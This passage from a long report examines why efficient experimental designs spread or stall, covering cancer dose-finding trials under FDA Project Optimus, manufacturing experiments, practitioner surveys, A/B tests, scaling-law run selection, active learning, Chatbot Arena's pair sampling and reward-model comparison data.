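The traditional approach suited chemotherapy, where a higher dose generally does more damage to both the tumor and the patient. Many newer drugs block a particular molecule, and once they have blocked nearly all of it, a higher dose adds side effects but little benefit. *Is more better?*, an analysis of published dose-finding trials, found that the probability of a response often did not increase with dose. *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, cites a report that nearly half of patients in late-stage trials of one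 class of targeted drugs needed a lower dose because of side effects. The article adds that the FDA had required further dosing studies for more than half of recently approved cancer drugs.

Patients had also complained. According to Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, an advocacy group surveyed about 1,200 people with metastatic breast cancer in 2020 and found that 43% had skipped at least one treatment because of side effects.

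This is compatible with the re-analysis by Silva and colleagues, in which 3+3 usually erred by recommending too low a dose, because the two complaints concern different periods of treatment. Dose-limiting toxicities usually count only if they occur in the first weeks, and 3+3 is cautious by that measure. But patients may take a targeted drug for many months, and a milder side effect that they could bear for three weeks can become intolerable. A better method of finding the maximum tolerated dose could even make this problem worse, by leading investigators to the higher dose more reliably.

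The FDA's final guidance, from August 2024, accordingly recommends that companies compare several doses directly, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them, and consider benefits and longer-term side effects as well as early toxicity. *BE-BOIN*, a paper on a newer version of BOIN, quotes the guidance's suggestion to "add more patients to existing dose-level cohorts". This practice, called backfilling, gives investigators more data on doses they have already judged tolerable while they continue to test higher ones.

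The guidance is not binding, but the FDA could press companies to follow it because they need the agency's permission to test a new drug on patients. Applied Clinical Trials (2023) reports a public warning that poorly justified doses could lead to a clinical hold, an order to delay or stop a trial.

### The rise at one research network

Project Optimus looks like a natural experiment because the FDA asked for better dose selection at a known date and the designs of later trials are on record. The best-known data come from the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, a US network that runs many phase I trials. Subbiah's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* covers 367 trials from 2021 to 2024. The share with Bayesian designs, a category that normally includes both the CRM and BOIN, rose from 48% to 75%. If the trials were spread fairly evenly over the four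 years, so large a change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even the starting figure is more than four times the share that Li and colleagues found in published trials from about the same period. Much of the gap probably comes from the years that usually pass between designing a trial and publishing its results. The Sarah Cannon researchers looked at protocols, the plans that investigators write before a trial starts, whereas publications from 2020–2022 mostly reflect designs chosen in the 2010s.

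The network's trials are also unusual. Riviere and colleagues describe the protocols as industry-sponsored, and Love, Brown and colleagues wrote in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* (2017) that many leading drug companies already used model-based designs routinely while academic researchers lagged. But commercial sponsorship cannot explain the whole gap, because in the published trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, industry trials used the CRM, BOIN or mTPI only slightly more often than academic ones (12% versus 9%). The companies that bring their trials to a large specialist network may be the ones with the most statisticians.

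Other evidence makes it doubtful that three-quarters of all phase I cancer trials now use such designs. AACR wrote in October 2025 that most first-in-human cancer trials still used 3+3, though it gave no count. Lopez-Rey, Carot-Sans and colleagues searched the main US trial registry for 2004 to 2024 and found Bayesian methods in only 640 of 84,850 cancer trials, or 0.75% (*Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials*, 2025). The share rose around 2011 and then stayed roughly flat.

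That registry figure is much too low as an estimate for dose-finding trials, because the 84,850 trials include every phase of research. The search could also miss relevant trials, because it relied on words such as "Bayesian" and "BOIN" and many registry entries don't describe how investigators will choose doses. Still, it should have picked up any large general increase after 2021. The results are more informative about where such designs took hold. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas alone sponsored 212 of the 640 trials, and statisticians there helped to develop BOIN and distribute software for it. As with the visitors to Fisher's department at Rothamsted, contact with the people who develop a method seems to help it spread.

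### How much of the rise belongs to the regulator

Project Optimus did not call for BOIN, the design whose use rose most visibly. The standard CRM and BOIN use only toxicity data, so they cannot identify the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm (Mukherjee, 2026, *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*). A company could have followed the guidance without BOIN by finding a maximum tolerated dose with 3+3 and then comparing two lower doses in a randomized trial. It could also have adopted BOIN for the first stage and ignored the rest of the guidance.

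The FDA encouraged BOIN more directly in 2021, when it gave the design a "fit-for-purpose" designation, a public statement that the agency considers a method suitable for a stated use. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that this increased BOIN's use in drug development. A company that used an unfamiliar design no longer had to wonder whether the FDA would object. The data cannot separate the effect of the designation from that of Project Optimus, because both came in 2021. They also cannot separate either effect from that of the spread of free BOIN software, or from a trend that began before 2014.

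The Sarah Cannon study follows only the group that the regulator was addressing. A convincing natural experiment would also need a comparison group, such as dose-finding trials for other diseases or cancer trials that no company meant to show to the FDA. If the use of Bayesian designs had grown just as fast in those trials, Project Optimus would explain little of the increase.

Plans to compare doses are a better test because the FDA specifically asked for them, but the reported figures conflict. Subbiah says that 30% of the trials "now include dose-optimization plans". Deepak Bhamidipati, the study's first author, said in the Targeted Oncology interview *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025) that fewer than 20% of protocols mentioned dose optimization in 2021, but the "vast majority" included a plan in 2024.

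The two statements are barely compatible if 30% is the average over all four years. If each year had the same number of trials and the share was 10% in 2021 and 80% in 2024, the two years between must have averaged 15%, so nearly the whole increase came in 2024. A steadier rise to about 50% would fit the average more naturally. The 30% figure is safer to use because it comes with a stated number of trials, while the other statement was a remark in an interview. Either way, the share seems to have risen substantially from a low base.

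The regulator therefore probably deserves more credit for the dose comparisons than for the Bayesian designs. To compare doses, a company has to enroll more patients and spend more time before it can start its large trials, and few companies had volunteered to do it. Switching from 3+3 to BOIN is a much smaller change, because investigators still treat patients in groups of three and follow a table.

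### Encouragement without a threat

In drug manufacturing, by contrast, regulators promoted designed experiments by name but did not require them. In 2005 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted Q8, a guideline on pharmaceutical development. Later revisions set out an approach called Quality by Design, in which a company decides what properties its product must have, finds out which ingredients and process settings affect them, and uses this knowledge to control production. The guideline lists formal experimental designs among the ways to gain this knowledge.

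It also lets a company propose a "design space", a set of combinations of materials and settings that the company has shown to give an acceptable product. The reward is that, once a regulator has approved the design space, the company can change materials and settings within it without new approval.

A tablet maker might want permission to dry its powder at any temperature from 50 to 60 °C for 20 to 40 minutes. If it tests the temperatures only at 30 minutes and the times only at 55 °C, it will not know whether 40 minutes at 60 °C spoils the drug. A factorial experiment covers that combination and shows whether temperature and time interact. So the guideline gave manufacturers a commercial reason to want the information that a one-factor-at-a-time experiment leaves out. But a company could still get approval the traditional way, with narrower fixed settings and tests of the finished product.

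Designed experiments became more visible in the following years. The rise in process-chemistry papers that Weissman and Anderson counted fits the timing of Q8 and its revisions, though the journal editor's earlier appeal to industry may explain the rise just as well. The share of drug applications that relied on a designed experiment would measure the guideline's effect much better.

A company that ignored the FDA's advice on cancer doses risked delaying a trial it was about to start, whereas one that ignored Quality by Design gave up some freedom to adjust its process after approval, a stage many drugs never reach.

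## What practitioners say stops them

Counts of trials and papers show which designs people used, but not why they didn't use others. Several groups of researchers have asked manufacturers, clinical trialists and people who label text for machine learning why. The answers mostly concern training, time and habit. Many of these researchers also promote the designs they asked about, so their results need checking against what practitioners do.

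### Manufacturers

For *Manufacturing Industries Need Design of Experiments* (2007), Tanco, Viles and colleagues sent questionnaires to more than 760 Basque Country firms with over 50 employees, and 138 (18%) replied. About 95% of respondents ran experiments. Of these, 80% changed one factor at a time, 39% tried out informed guesses, and only 20% followed a statistical method chosen in advance. Some firms used more than one approach.

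Only 3% of firms used designed experiments frequently, which is closer to routine adoption. Among large firms, 29% had used them and 39% of those did so frequently, so about 11% of all large firms were frequent users. By the same calculation, about 1% of small and medium-sized firms were.

When the researchers listed several possible problems with the method, 43% of respondents chose not knowing how to apply the theory to real cases, and 37% chose the lack of a clear procedure. The researchers had a stake in the second answer because their article goes on to present a procedure they had developed.

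*Barriers faced by engineers when applying design of experiments* (Tanco, Viles and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 101 academics, consultants and practitioners in Europe with an interest in designed experiments, recruited partly through a network that promotes statistics in industry. They rated 16 business, educational and technical barriers drawn from the literature, and put low managerial commitment and engineers' weakness in statistics at the top. Managers might have ranked the barriers differently, and respondents who teach statistics are likely to notice when engineers are weak in it.

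*Design of experiments in the service industry* (Antony, Viles and colleagues, 2020) reports similar problems in service companies. The survey covered 109 people from more than 20 countries, including Six Sigma Black Belts, consultants and academics. Over 40% of the process-improvement professionals in services had no hands-on experience with designed experiments.

### Clinical trialists

The survey in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* reached 200 people involved or interested in early trials, mostly in Britain, and 79 replied (40%). More than half of the replies came from people who had registered for a workshop on dose-finding. Respondents most often named three barriers: lack of training (57%), chief investigators' preference for the 3+3 design (53%) and limited resources for designing a study before it had funding (50%).

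The most common theme in respondents' written comments was experience of a model-based trial that had turned out slower or larger than a typical 3+3 trial. The researchers replied that a model-based design is meant to find a better dose, and so prevent failures in later, more expensive trials, rather than to shrink the first trial. That may be correct, but the team running the first trial still has to find the extra patients or time.

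In *Cross-sector surveys assessing perceptions of key stakeholders towards barriers, concerns and facilitators*, Dimairo, Julious and colleagues (2015) asked about adaptive designs in the large trials that confirm whether a treatment works. They received replies from 30 of 55 British clinical trials units, 17 of 25 companies and 86 of 212 members of public funding boards and panels. The trials units ranked the lack of "bridge funding", which pays for design work before a grant arrives, as the top barrier. Of the 25 units that answered, 8 called this barrier extremely important. Companies were more concerned about practical complexity, data systems too slow to support decisions during a trial, and the risk of losing regulatory approval.

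The funders acknowledged their own preference for traditional designs, but 60% also said that researchers' failure to explain adequately why they wanted an adaptive design was at least a moderately important obstacle. A unit without money to work out its design in detail will probably also explain it poorly, so the two groups may be giving different accounts of the same problem.

### Language-technology researchers

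Machine-learning researchers have their own adaptive design, called active learning. People label a few texts, software trains a model on them, and the model helps choose which texts people label next. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the texts the model is least sure about. If the model gives one customer review a 99% chance of being a complaint and another a 52% chance, a person labels the second.

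Tomanek and Olsson (2009), in *A Web Survey on the Use of Active Learning to Support Annotation*, used research mailing lists to recruit people who label text. Of the 147 who began the questionnaire, 54 finished it, and 11 of these (20%) had used active learning in a labeling project. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, repeated the survey on a larger scale with help from Tomanek and Olsson. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 171 people started the main questions and 144 finished, but nobody knows how many saw the invitation. Most respondents worked in universities, though many were in industry, and Europeans were overrepresented.

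Of the 120 respondents who had lacked labeled data and tried a computational remedy, 63 had used active learning, which gives the headline figure of 53%. Those 63 are 44% of all 144 respondents. The researchers had recruited partly by writing personally to about 600 people who had published on active learning. Without the 33 respondents who came through those letters, 36 of 111 (32%) had used the method.

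Some users had only tried it in simulations, where a computer reveals labels that already exist. Only 48 of the 144 had used it with human annotators. That 33% is the fairest figure to compare with the 20% in 2009, though it still includes the invited authors. Use may well have grown, but the samples were small and recruited differently, so much of the difference could be due to chance or to who answered.

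The reasons for not using active learning are harder to compare, because the 2009 percentages don't fit the 43 non-users they are supposed to describe. For example, 17.8% of 43 is 7.65 people. All the published figures fit a total of 73 answers, which makes sense because people could give more than one reason. Converting them back into people gives this comparison:

| Reason for not using active learning | 2009 (43 people) | 2024–25 (57 people) |
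|---|---|---|
| Insufficient expertise | 44% | 49% |
| Effort of setting it up | 30% | 37% |
| Not convinced that it would help | 35% | 25% |
| Had never heard of it | 19% | 25% |
| Did not suit the project | 33% | 9% |

The last row fell partly because the newer survey listed some objections separately. Ten of the 57 wanted to avoid biasing their collection of texts, which respondents in 2009 had often counted as a project requirement. Texts that confused one model are a poor basis for estimating how common complaints are or for training a different kind of model. Another 18 knew of no suitable software, and 12 could not estimate the saving in advance.

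When asked about future projects, 30 of 56 non-users said they would consider the method, 21 said they knew too little to answer, and only one ruled it out.

People who had used active learning with annotators since 2020 described 33 projects. They rated 30 of these as successful and said active learning had been effective in 22. In 28 cases they would use it again without reservation. These are only impressions, because a team would need to label a second set of texts chosen at random to find out whether the method had saved any work, and that would take more work than the method could save on most projects.

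Users complained in 2009 that annotators sat idle while the software chose the next texts, but that complaint has largely disappeared. In the newer survey, about half of users said they would accept a wait of ten hours or more. Annotators can do other work during a predictable overnight wait, so the length of a delay may matter less than whether a team can plan around it.

### Which barriers belong to the organization

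Some of these complaints are about the organization, such as who pays for a design, who benefits, what managers support and what staff already know. Others are about the work itself, such as set-up effort, software, slow results and conclusions that are hard to explain. The distinction matters because a better design can remove some barriers but not others.

Rogers's theory of innovation helps to separate the reasons practitioners give. He argued that an innovation spreads faster if potential users see it as better than what they have (relative advantage), suited to how they work (compatibility) and easy to understand (low complexity). It also helps if they can try it on a small scale (trialability) and if others can see its results (observability).

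| Attribute | Barriers that practitioners name | Where the barrier mostly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Uncertain saving, larger or slower trials | In the design and the problem, but the organization determines who benefits |
| Compatibility | Preference for 3+3, no money before a grant, slow data collection | In the organization |
| Complexity | Difficult statistics, too many choices, set-up effort | In the design, though training helps |
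| Trialability | A first attempt requires new skills and systems | In both |
| Observability | "Black box" decisions, savings that nobody sees | In the design |

A design's relative advantage depends on the organization because the design can burden one group while benefiting another. Suppose an adaptive trial takes a statistician 20 more days to plan than a conventional one, and one grant application in four succeeds. The trials unit then spends 80 extra days for each trial it gets to run, 60 of them on trials that never happen. If the trial stops early, the funder saves money, but some of the staff may lose their contracts. The public units in the survey by Dimairo and colleagues gave this worry middling importance. The review *Stakeholder perspectives on adaptive clinical trials* lists a workshop recommendation that the US National Institutes of Health fund the planning of such trials,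 which would directly address the planning burden.

In a drug company, one budget covers both the dose-finding trial and the later trials that fail if the dose is wrong. According to *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, such failures led companies to change. AstraZeneca had used model-based designs for all its early dose-escalation cancer trials since 2014, and they were also standard at Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim. Each company had paid for the preparation. AstraZeneca ran an education program and prepared the possible dosing decisions before each meeting, Roche wrote its own software, and Boehringer Ingelheim gave staff template text for protocols. Employees of the three companies supplied this information as co-authors of the article.

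*Challenges in implementing model-based phase I designs* (Frangou, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) describes a grant-funded university unit in Britain that was running its first trial with a model-based design. For that one trial, the statistician, the chief investigator and the trial manager all needed new skills, and the unit had to change how it sought funding and collected data. It had no way to start small, as a baker can by trying a factorial design in one afternoon.

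Statisticians outside a hospital can reduce a design's complexity more easily than they can remove the other obstacles. With BOIN, investigators look up decisions in a printed table instead of repeating the CRM's calculations, and the hospital doesn't have to change its budget or management. Active learning, however, has become more complex. Romberg and colleagues argue that every new selection rule gives users another choice to make, and they want researchers to simplify existing methods before inventing more.

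The people running an experiment, like outsiders, have trouble seeing the benefits of a better design. In *Lost in Space, Found in Data*, slides published by the software company JMP, Lendrem points out that simple experiments on complicated problems tend to produce data that support the experimenter's first choices. For example, a baker who tests the oven first gets a taller loaf but never bakes the tallest possible one, so she has no reason to think her method failed.

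### Checking the answers against behavior

People who answer a survey about a statistical method are likely to be more interested in it than people who don't. Two trials units and six funders told Dimairo and colleagues they had not taken part because they knew too little about adaptive designs. The surveys therefore probably understate how common ignorance is. They may also have missed people who looked into a design, decided it wasn't worth the trouble and didn't want to discuss it further.

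The researchers' aims also influenced the questions. Cornelius and Bond (2015) report in *Addressing the barriers to implementing model based designs in dose escalation studies* that British statisticians met in 2014 to agree on a strategy for promoting model-based methods, then set up a working group to explore the barriers. Cornelius later co-authored the 2017 survey of dose-finding trialists, whose questions focused on resources, knowledge, training and implementation. None of those themes covers the possibility that the new design offers too little benefit, and the closest objection to that appeared in the free comments.

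Some of the language researchers did cite doubts about the gain from active learning. Of the 57 non-users, 14 were not convinced that it would cut costs and 12 could not estimate its effect beforehand. These groups may overlap, so between 25% and 46% of non-users had such doubts. Benchmark results give these doubts some support.

Lack of software is one of the weaker explanations. Free programs for the CRM existed by 2017. In the dose-finding survey that year, 16 of 30 statisticians said they had suitable software, and 25 of 30 chief investigators said they had statistical support. Yet most of the published trials that Li and colleagues reviewed still used the 3+3 design. Among recent users of active learning, eight blamed disappointing results on a lack of suitable tools, but four of them had used a tool that supported the method. Those four were presumably complaining about how well the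 tools worked.

Lack of training is a better-supported explanation, but training alone isn't enough. In the Basque survey, 39% of firms that used Six Sigma had used designed experiments, compared with 18% of other firms. Some of that gap probably reflects size, since large firms were more likely to use both. Half of the Basque respondents were familiar with Taguchi's methods, which engineers generally find simple, but only one in seven of those applied them. Among the British trials units, 48% said that not knowing the benefits of adaptive designs was not a barrier at all.

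Investigators do prefer 3+3, but saying so mostly restates the behavior that needs explaining. Riviere and colleagues attribute the rule's long use largely to its simplicity. The preference also seems to weaken when circumstances change, since use of Bayesian designs rose quickly at one large research network after Project Optimus began. There can also be good reasons for a habit. NIAB, for example, kept the half-drill strip partly because farmers could judge the results for themselves.

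The explanation based on who pays and who benefits fits the differences between sectors. Public trials units ranked the lack of bridge funding as their main obstacle, while companies, which can pay a statistician without first winning a grant, had other concerns. The large drug companies that bear the cost of a wrong dose made the newer designs standard. But in the published trials that Li and colleagues reviewed, industry used these designs only slightly more often than universities did. Paying for the later trials may therefore encourage adoption mainly at companies large enough to employ their own specialists.

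Practitioners may also keep their usual designs because the gain from switching is too small to be worth the trouble, a reason the surveys mostly left out. This fits much of the record. It could explain why agronomists kept using complete blocks and why investigators kept using the 3+3 design in trials with only two or three doses. It could not explain the use of 3+3 in trials with many dose levels, where investigators had the most to gain from switching.

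## Which designs software and machine-learning teams took up

Large software companies face few of the obstacles that manufacturers and public trials units describe. They employ statisticians, collect results automatically and can run an experiment on millions of users. Machine-learning researchers can often repeat an experiment by changing a line of code. These two groups are the closest precedents for AI labs. If efficient designs were rare only because teams lacked training, money and quick results, both groups should use them heavily.

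### Online experiments

In an A/B test, software randomly shows each user the current version of a product or a changed one, and the company compares the two groups. Microsoft runs hundreds of these tests every day, according to its *A/B Interactions*. Planned factorial tests are much rarer. In slides about online experiments, Kohavi (2016) described multivariable designs as "rarely used by our teams" at Microsoft. According to Spotify's *What is Multivariate Testing?*, the company's 300 or more teams mostly compare one or more changed versions with the current one, and keep factorial tests for cases where interactions are the main question.

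Spotify's first reason is traffic. Three changes with two options each make eight combinations. The company likens these to eight parallel experiments, so a two-week test might take six to eight weeks. That reasoning holds if a team wants to compare the eight combinations with one another, but not if it wants the average effect of each change, because every user counts toward all three comparisons, as every loaf did in the baker's factorial.

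Interactions do need more traffic. With two changes, the estimate of how much one alters the effect of the other has four times the variance of a main effect. A team that wants to detect an interaction half as large as a main effect, with the same reliability, needs 16 times as many users. Spotify also says that interactions are usually small and that product teams find them hard to interpret. (It sells an experimentation platform built around the simpler tests, so it has an interest in recommending them.)

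Companies already get most of the efficiency of a factorial design without planning one. Microsoft usually lets each user take part in many tests at once and assigns users independently in each. If one test changes the order of search results and another changes the page layout, users fall into four equally likely combinations, which is a two-factor factorial design. Each team analyzes only its own change, and nobody calls the result a factorial design, so counting planned factorials greatly understates how often companies vary several things together.

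They mostly give up a systematic look at interactions. Microsoft checked how much this matters by comparing every pair of tests on every metric for one day in each of four products. It found no sign of interactions in three products. In the fourth, it found them in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of test pair and metric, and none of these involved a change that significantly helped one group of users while significantly harming another. The check could have missed small interactions, but they would seldom alter a decision to launch a feature.

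Interactions between tests may be a bigger problem at other companies. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study from a large e-commerce company in which many simultaneous tests interacted significantly, often making a change look better than it was. Tests are more likely to interact when several teams alter the same checkout page than when teams work on separate parts of a search engine.

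Planned factorials are rare more because they are hard to coordinate than because teams lack the software. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes an in-house language that Facebook already had for specifying them. But *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026), from LinkedIn, calls factorials impractical when different teams launch tests independently, on different schedules and for different groups of users. It proposes analyzing the overlapping tests together afterwards, so teams can keep launching them independently.

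Wen and colleagues propose that companies instead merge overlapping tests into one large factorial. The company would test a sample of the combinations and predict the rest, assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the results. It would drop the weakest options, then repeatedly test the remaining combinations and discard the worse half. The method did well on 1,680 product bundles constructed from records of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, but this was a replay of old data. Neither 2026 proposal is evidence that companies have started planning more factorials.

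### Choosing training settings

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the batch size, the amount of data it processes per step. Some researchers adjust them by hand, often one at a time. Others run a grid, which is a full factorial design. In random search, researchers draw combinations at random from chosen ranges. Bayesian search is the same adaptive method that some chemists use to choose their next reaction.

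Random search can beat a grid, even though it looks like the absence of a design. With 16 runs and two hyperparameters, a four-by-four grid covers only four values of each, while random search covers 16. If only the learning rate matters, 12 of the grid's 16 runs just repeat learning rates already tried.

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained language models of different sizes with randomly chosen settings. As the models grew, the effective number of hyperparameters (roughly, how many independent directions still affect the result near the best setting) fell to about one. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. At those rates, a researcher needs 37 random runs to have a 95% chance of finding such a setting for the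 smaller model, but only ten for the larger one.

A researcher may lose little by tuning a large model casually, but tuning small models casually is risky if the researcher then uses them to predict how large ones will perform.

### Placing small runs to predict large ones

AI developers cannot afford to train a very large model several times to find the best size and amount of data. They train many small models instead and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) of a larger one. The most common formula is

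loss = *E* + *A*/*p*^*a* + *B*/*d*^*b*,

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the amount of training data, and the other five letters are unknown numbers that researchers estimate from the small runs.

Scaling studies are designed experiments in a broad sense, but their designs are seldom optimal. Much as in response-surface experiments, researchers vary model size and data together, fit a surface and use it to choose the settings for an expensive run. One influential study, known as Chinchilla, used more than 400 training runs. Unlike in textbook designs, researchers usually pick the runs by hand, without calculating what each would add, and the model they care about lies far outside the range they test.

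Scaling-law experiments can fail when researchers try too few hyperparameter settings at each model size. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying the number of settings tried at each size. With four or 16 settings, they found no reliable law. With 64, they found a law, but it predicted the performance of larger models poorly. It was accurate only with 256. They write that researchers commonly tune over a small grid, though they do not count how many do, and they offer this as a reason why earlier studies judged small models unreliable.

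The extra runs take little compute at small model sizes. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million or 65,000 with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget among sizes. Errors at the smallest and largest sizes distort the prediction more than errors in the middle, much as the end points of a line determine its slope. Extra tuning also helps more when fewer hyperparameters matter. Doubling the number of runs halves the expected tuning error if two hyperparameters matter and cuts it to a quarter if only one does. Lourie and colleagues solved the resulting optimization problem but did not carry out the plan, which they left to future work.

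Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, went further and tested computed designs on results from existing scaling studies. Their method starts with some cheap runs and finds several versions of the scaling formula that fit the results well. For each remaining run, it calculates how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the large models of interest, adjusts for cost, and picks the run that scores best. It then refits the formula and repeats.

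They compared rules for choosing runs on eight kinds of scaling problem. The budget was 10% of the cost of all the available runs in six of them and 50% in the other two. A score of 1 means perfect prediction of the held-out large models, and 0 means no better than guessing their average:

| How the runs were chosen | Average score over the eight problems |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 |
| D-optimal | 0.61 |
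| To minimize prediction variance, using one best-fitting formula | 0.77 |
| The new method, using several plausible formulas | 0.79 |
| All available runs, at full cost | 0.71 |

Most of the gain came from a classical idea, choosing runs that make the important predictions precise. D-optimality did worse because it makes parameter estimates precise whether or not those parameters matter for the large model. Using every run was also slightly worse than using a well-chosen few, probably because the formula is only approximately right and the many low-compute runs skew the fit toward small models. Box and Draper studied this kind of error.

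The comparison with random choice somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since researchers who pick runs by hand presumably do better than chance. The averages also include a harder task, predicting the best learning rate and batch size, on which even the new method scored only 0.22. No such method can predict an abrupt change that appears only in large models.

*Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) chose new language-model training runs for the information they would provide. The paper identifies only one earlier work that used similar principles to learn scaling laws, which replayed an existing benchmark. In the published record, optimal design arrived about six years after scaling laws became influential, though AI companies may have used such methods privately.

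### Why active learning disappointed

Active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label, has had far longer to spread. Yet many language researchers surveyed by Romberg and colleagues doubted it would save them anything, and benchmarks give some support to their doubts.

Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues ran the largest test, reported in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025). They combined 92 classification datasets, 28 implementations of selection rules, six batch sizes (how many examples people label per round), three kinds of model, and 100 different starting points per dataset. Running the more than 4.6 million combinations took about 3.6 million hours of processor time. The datasets were already labeled, so they hid the labels and revealed each one when a rule selected that example.

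Only margin-based rules beat random selection overall. These rules choose examples whose two most likely categories are nearly tied. Suppose a model gives one customer review a 49% chance of being a complaint, 48% of being a question and 3% of being praise, and gives another review 40%, 30% and 30%. A margin rule picks the first review. A rule that picks the review whose most likely category has the lowest probability chooses the second, though both rules are meant to measure uncertainty.

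On most datasets, the rules differed by less than 1%, and no rule did well on all of them. When accuracy rises slowly as labels are added, even a small gain in accuracy can save many labels, but the savings may not cover the cost of setting up the method. Gonsior and colleagues quote a price of $6.40 for outlining the objects in one image. If active learning saved a tenth of the labels on 1,000 images, it would save $640, which would pay for little of an engineer's time.

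Active learning also has settings of its own, and even the choice of software affected the results. Two implementations of one rule, QUIRE, gave results with a correlation of only 44.5%. When Gonsior and colleagues drew random subsets of fewer than about 2,000 combinations from their grid, the rankings of the rules often disagreed with the full results. They needed about 4,000 for a dependable ranking, which helps explain why smaller studies contradict one another. A team with a real project gets to try only one combination. To find out whether another would have worked better, it has to pay for more labeling, the expense it was using active learning to reduce.

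The chosen examples may also suit only the model used to choose them. They lie near the boundary where that model confuses two categories. If a later model's boundary is elsewhere, the data may contain few useful examples near it and too many in a region the later model already handles well. Gonsior and colleagues did not train one model on examples chosen with another. Their three models ended up with largely the same examples, but so did two separate implementations of random selection, so the overlap is weak evidence that the data would transfer.

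The study used fairly small datasets of 100 to 20,000 examples and no large language models. It also counted failed or very slow runs as zero, which lowered the ranking of some complicated rules. Its results are a good reason not to expect large savings from active learning by default, but they don't rule out such savings for a particular task.

### Chatbot Arena's choice of pairs

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, so the operators had to decide which pairs to show.

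Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give their rule. The probability of showing a pair is proportional to

*s*/√*n* − *s*/√(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of votes the pair already has and *s* is the estimated standard deviation of its results. This is the amount by which one more vote should narrow the pair's confidence interval. With equal *s*, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as a pair with 400. Close contests also appear more often, because their results vary more. When the operators calculate the models' Bradley–Terry scores, they give less weight to votes on pairs that the rule shows often, so that these pairs don't dominate the ranking.

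Chiang and colleagues measured the saving by fitting scores to 213,576 real votes and simulating new votes from them. Random pairing needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a set precision, and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. Random pairing needed 17,200 votes to estimate the scores that determine the ranking, and the adaptive rule needed 16,400. That second saving is only about 5%, or less than a day of voting at the site's rate of 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day.

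The operators probably adopted the rule because it required almost no extra work. They had already calculated the quantities in the formula, votes arrived immediately, and visitors did not have to do anything differently. The people who devised the rule also ran the website, so they did not need to persuade another team to use it. Their paper documents the practice in early 2024 but does not show that LMArena still chooses pairs this way.

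*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes selecting the prompt as well as the pair of models to compare, since two models may be nearly equal on travel advice and far apart on programming. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) instead aims to learn which model should answer each prompt. On a small set of recorded comparisons, its adaptive rule matched the recorded preferences nearly 80% of the time, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing. It also reports a substantial improvement on about 33,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, again by replaying votes already cast.

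## How preference data can be chosen by design

Chatbot Arena's operators choose only which two models to compare, because visitors supply the prompts and the votes. A developer who buys ratings to train a language model can choose the prompts, which responses to pair, who rates each pair, how many people rate the same pair, and whether to collect the ratings before or during training.

Developers have the most choice over which responses to pair, because a model can write extra responses for much less than people charge to rate them. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers usually have the starting model write several responses to each prompt and then draw two at random. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) suggests generating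 more responses than usual and paying for ratings of only the most informative pairs.

### What one comparison teaches

A reward model first turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers called features. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 4,096. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features. If *x* is the list of differences between the features of two responses, and θ is the list of weights, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives the probability that a rater prefers the first response as

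*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵀ*x*)).

Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

Let *y* be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the rating is *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to the weights is (*y* − *p*)*x*. The information in the rating is the average of this slope times its own transpose. Since the average of (*y* − *p*)² is *p*(1 − *p*), one comparison contributes

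*p*(1 − *p*) *x**x*ᵀ.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also applied to the toxicologist's choice of doses. It is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.9 and about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. If raters prefer one response 90% of the time, a developer needs nearly three ratings to learn as much as from one rating of an evenly matched pair with the same difference in features. At 95%, the developer needs more than five.

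An even match is not enough, though, because the other factor depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose a reward model uses only two features, accuracy and brevity, and raters give each a weight of 1:

| First response compared with the second | Difference in accuracy | Difference in brevity | Chance that a rater prefers it | *p*(1 − *p*) | Information about the weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
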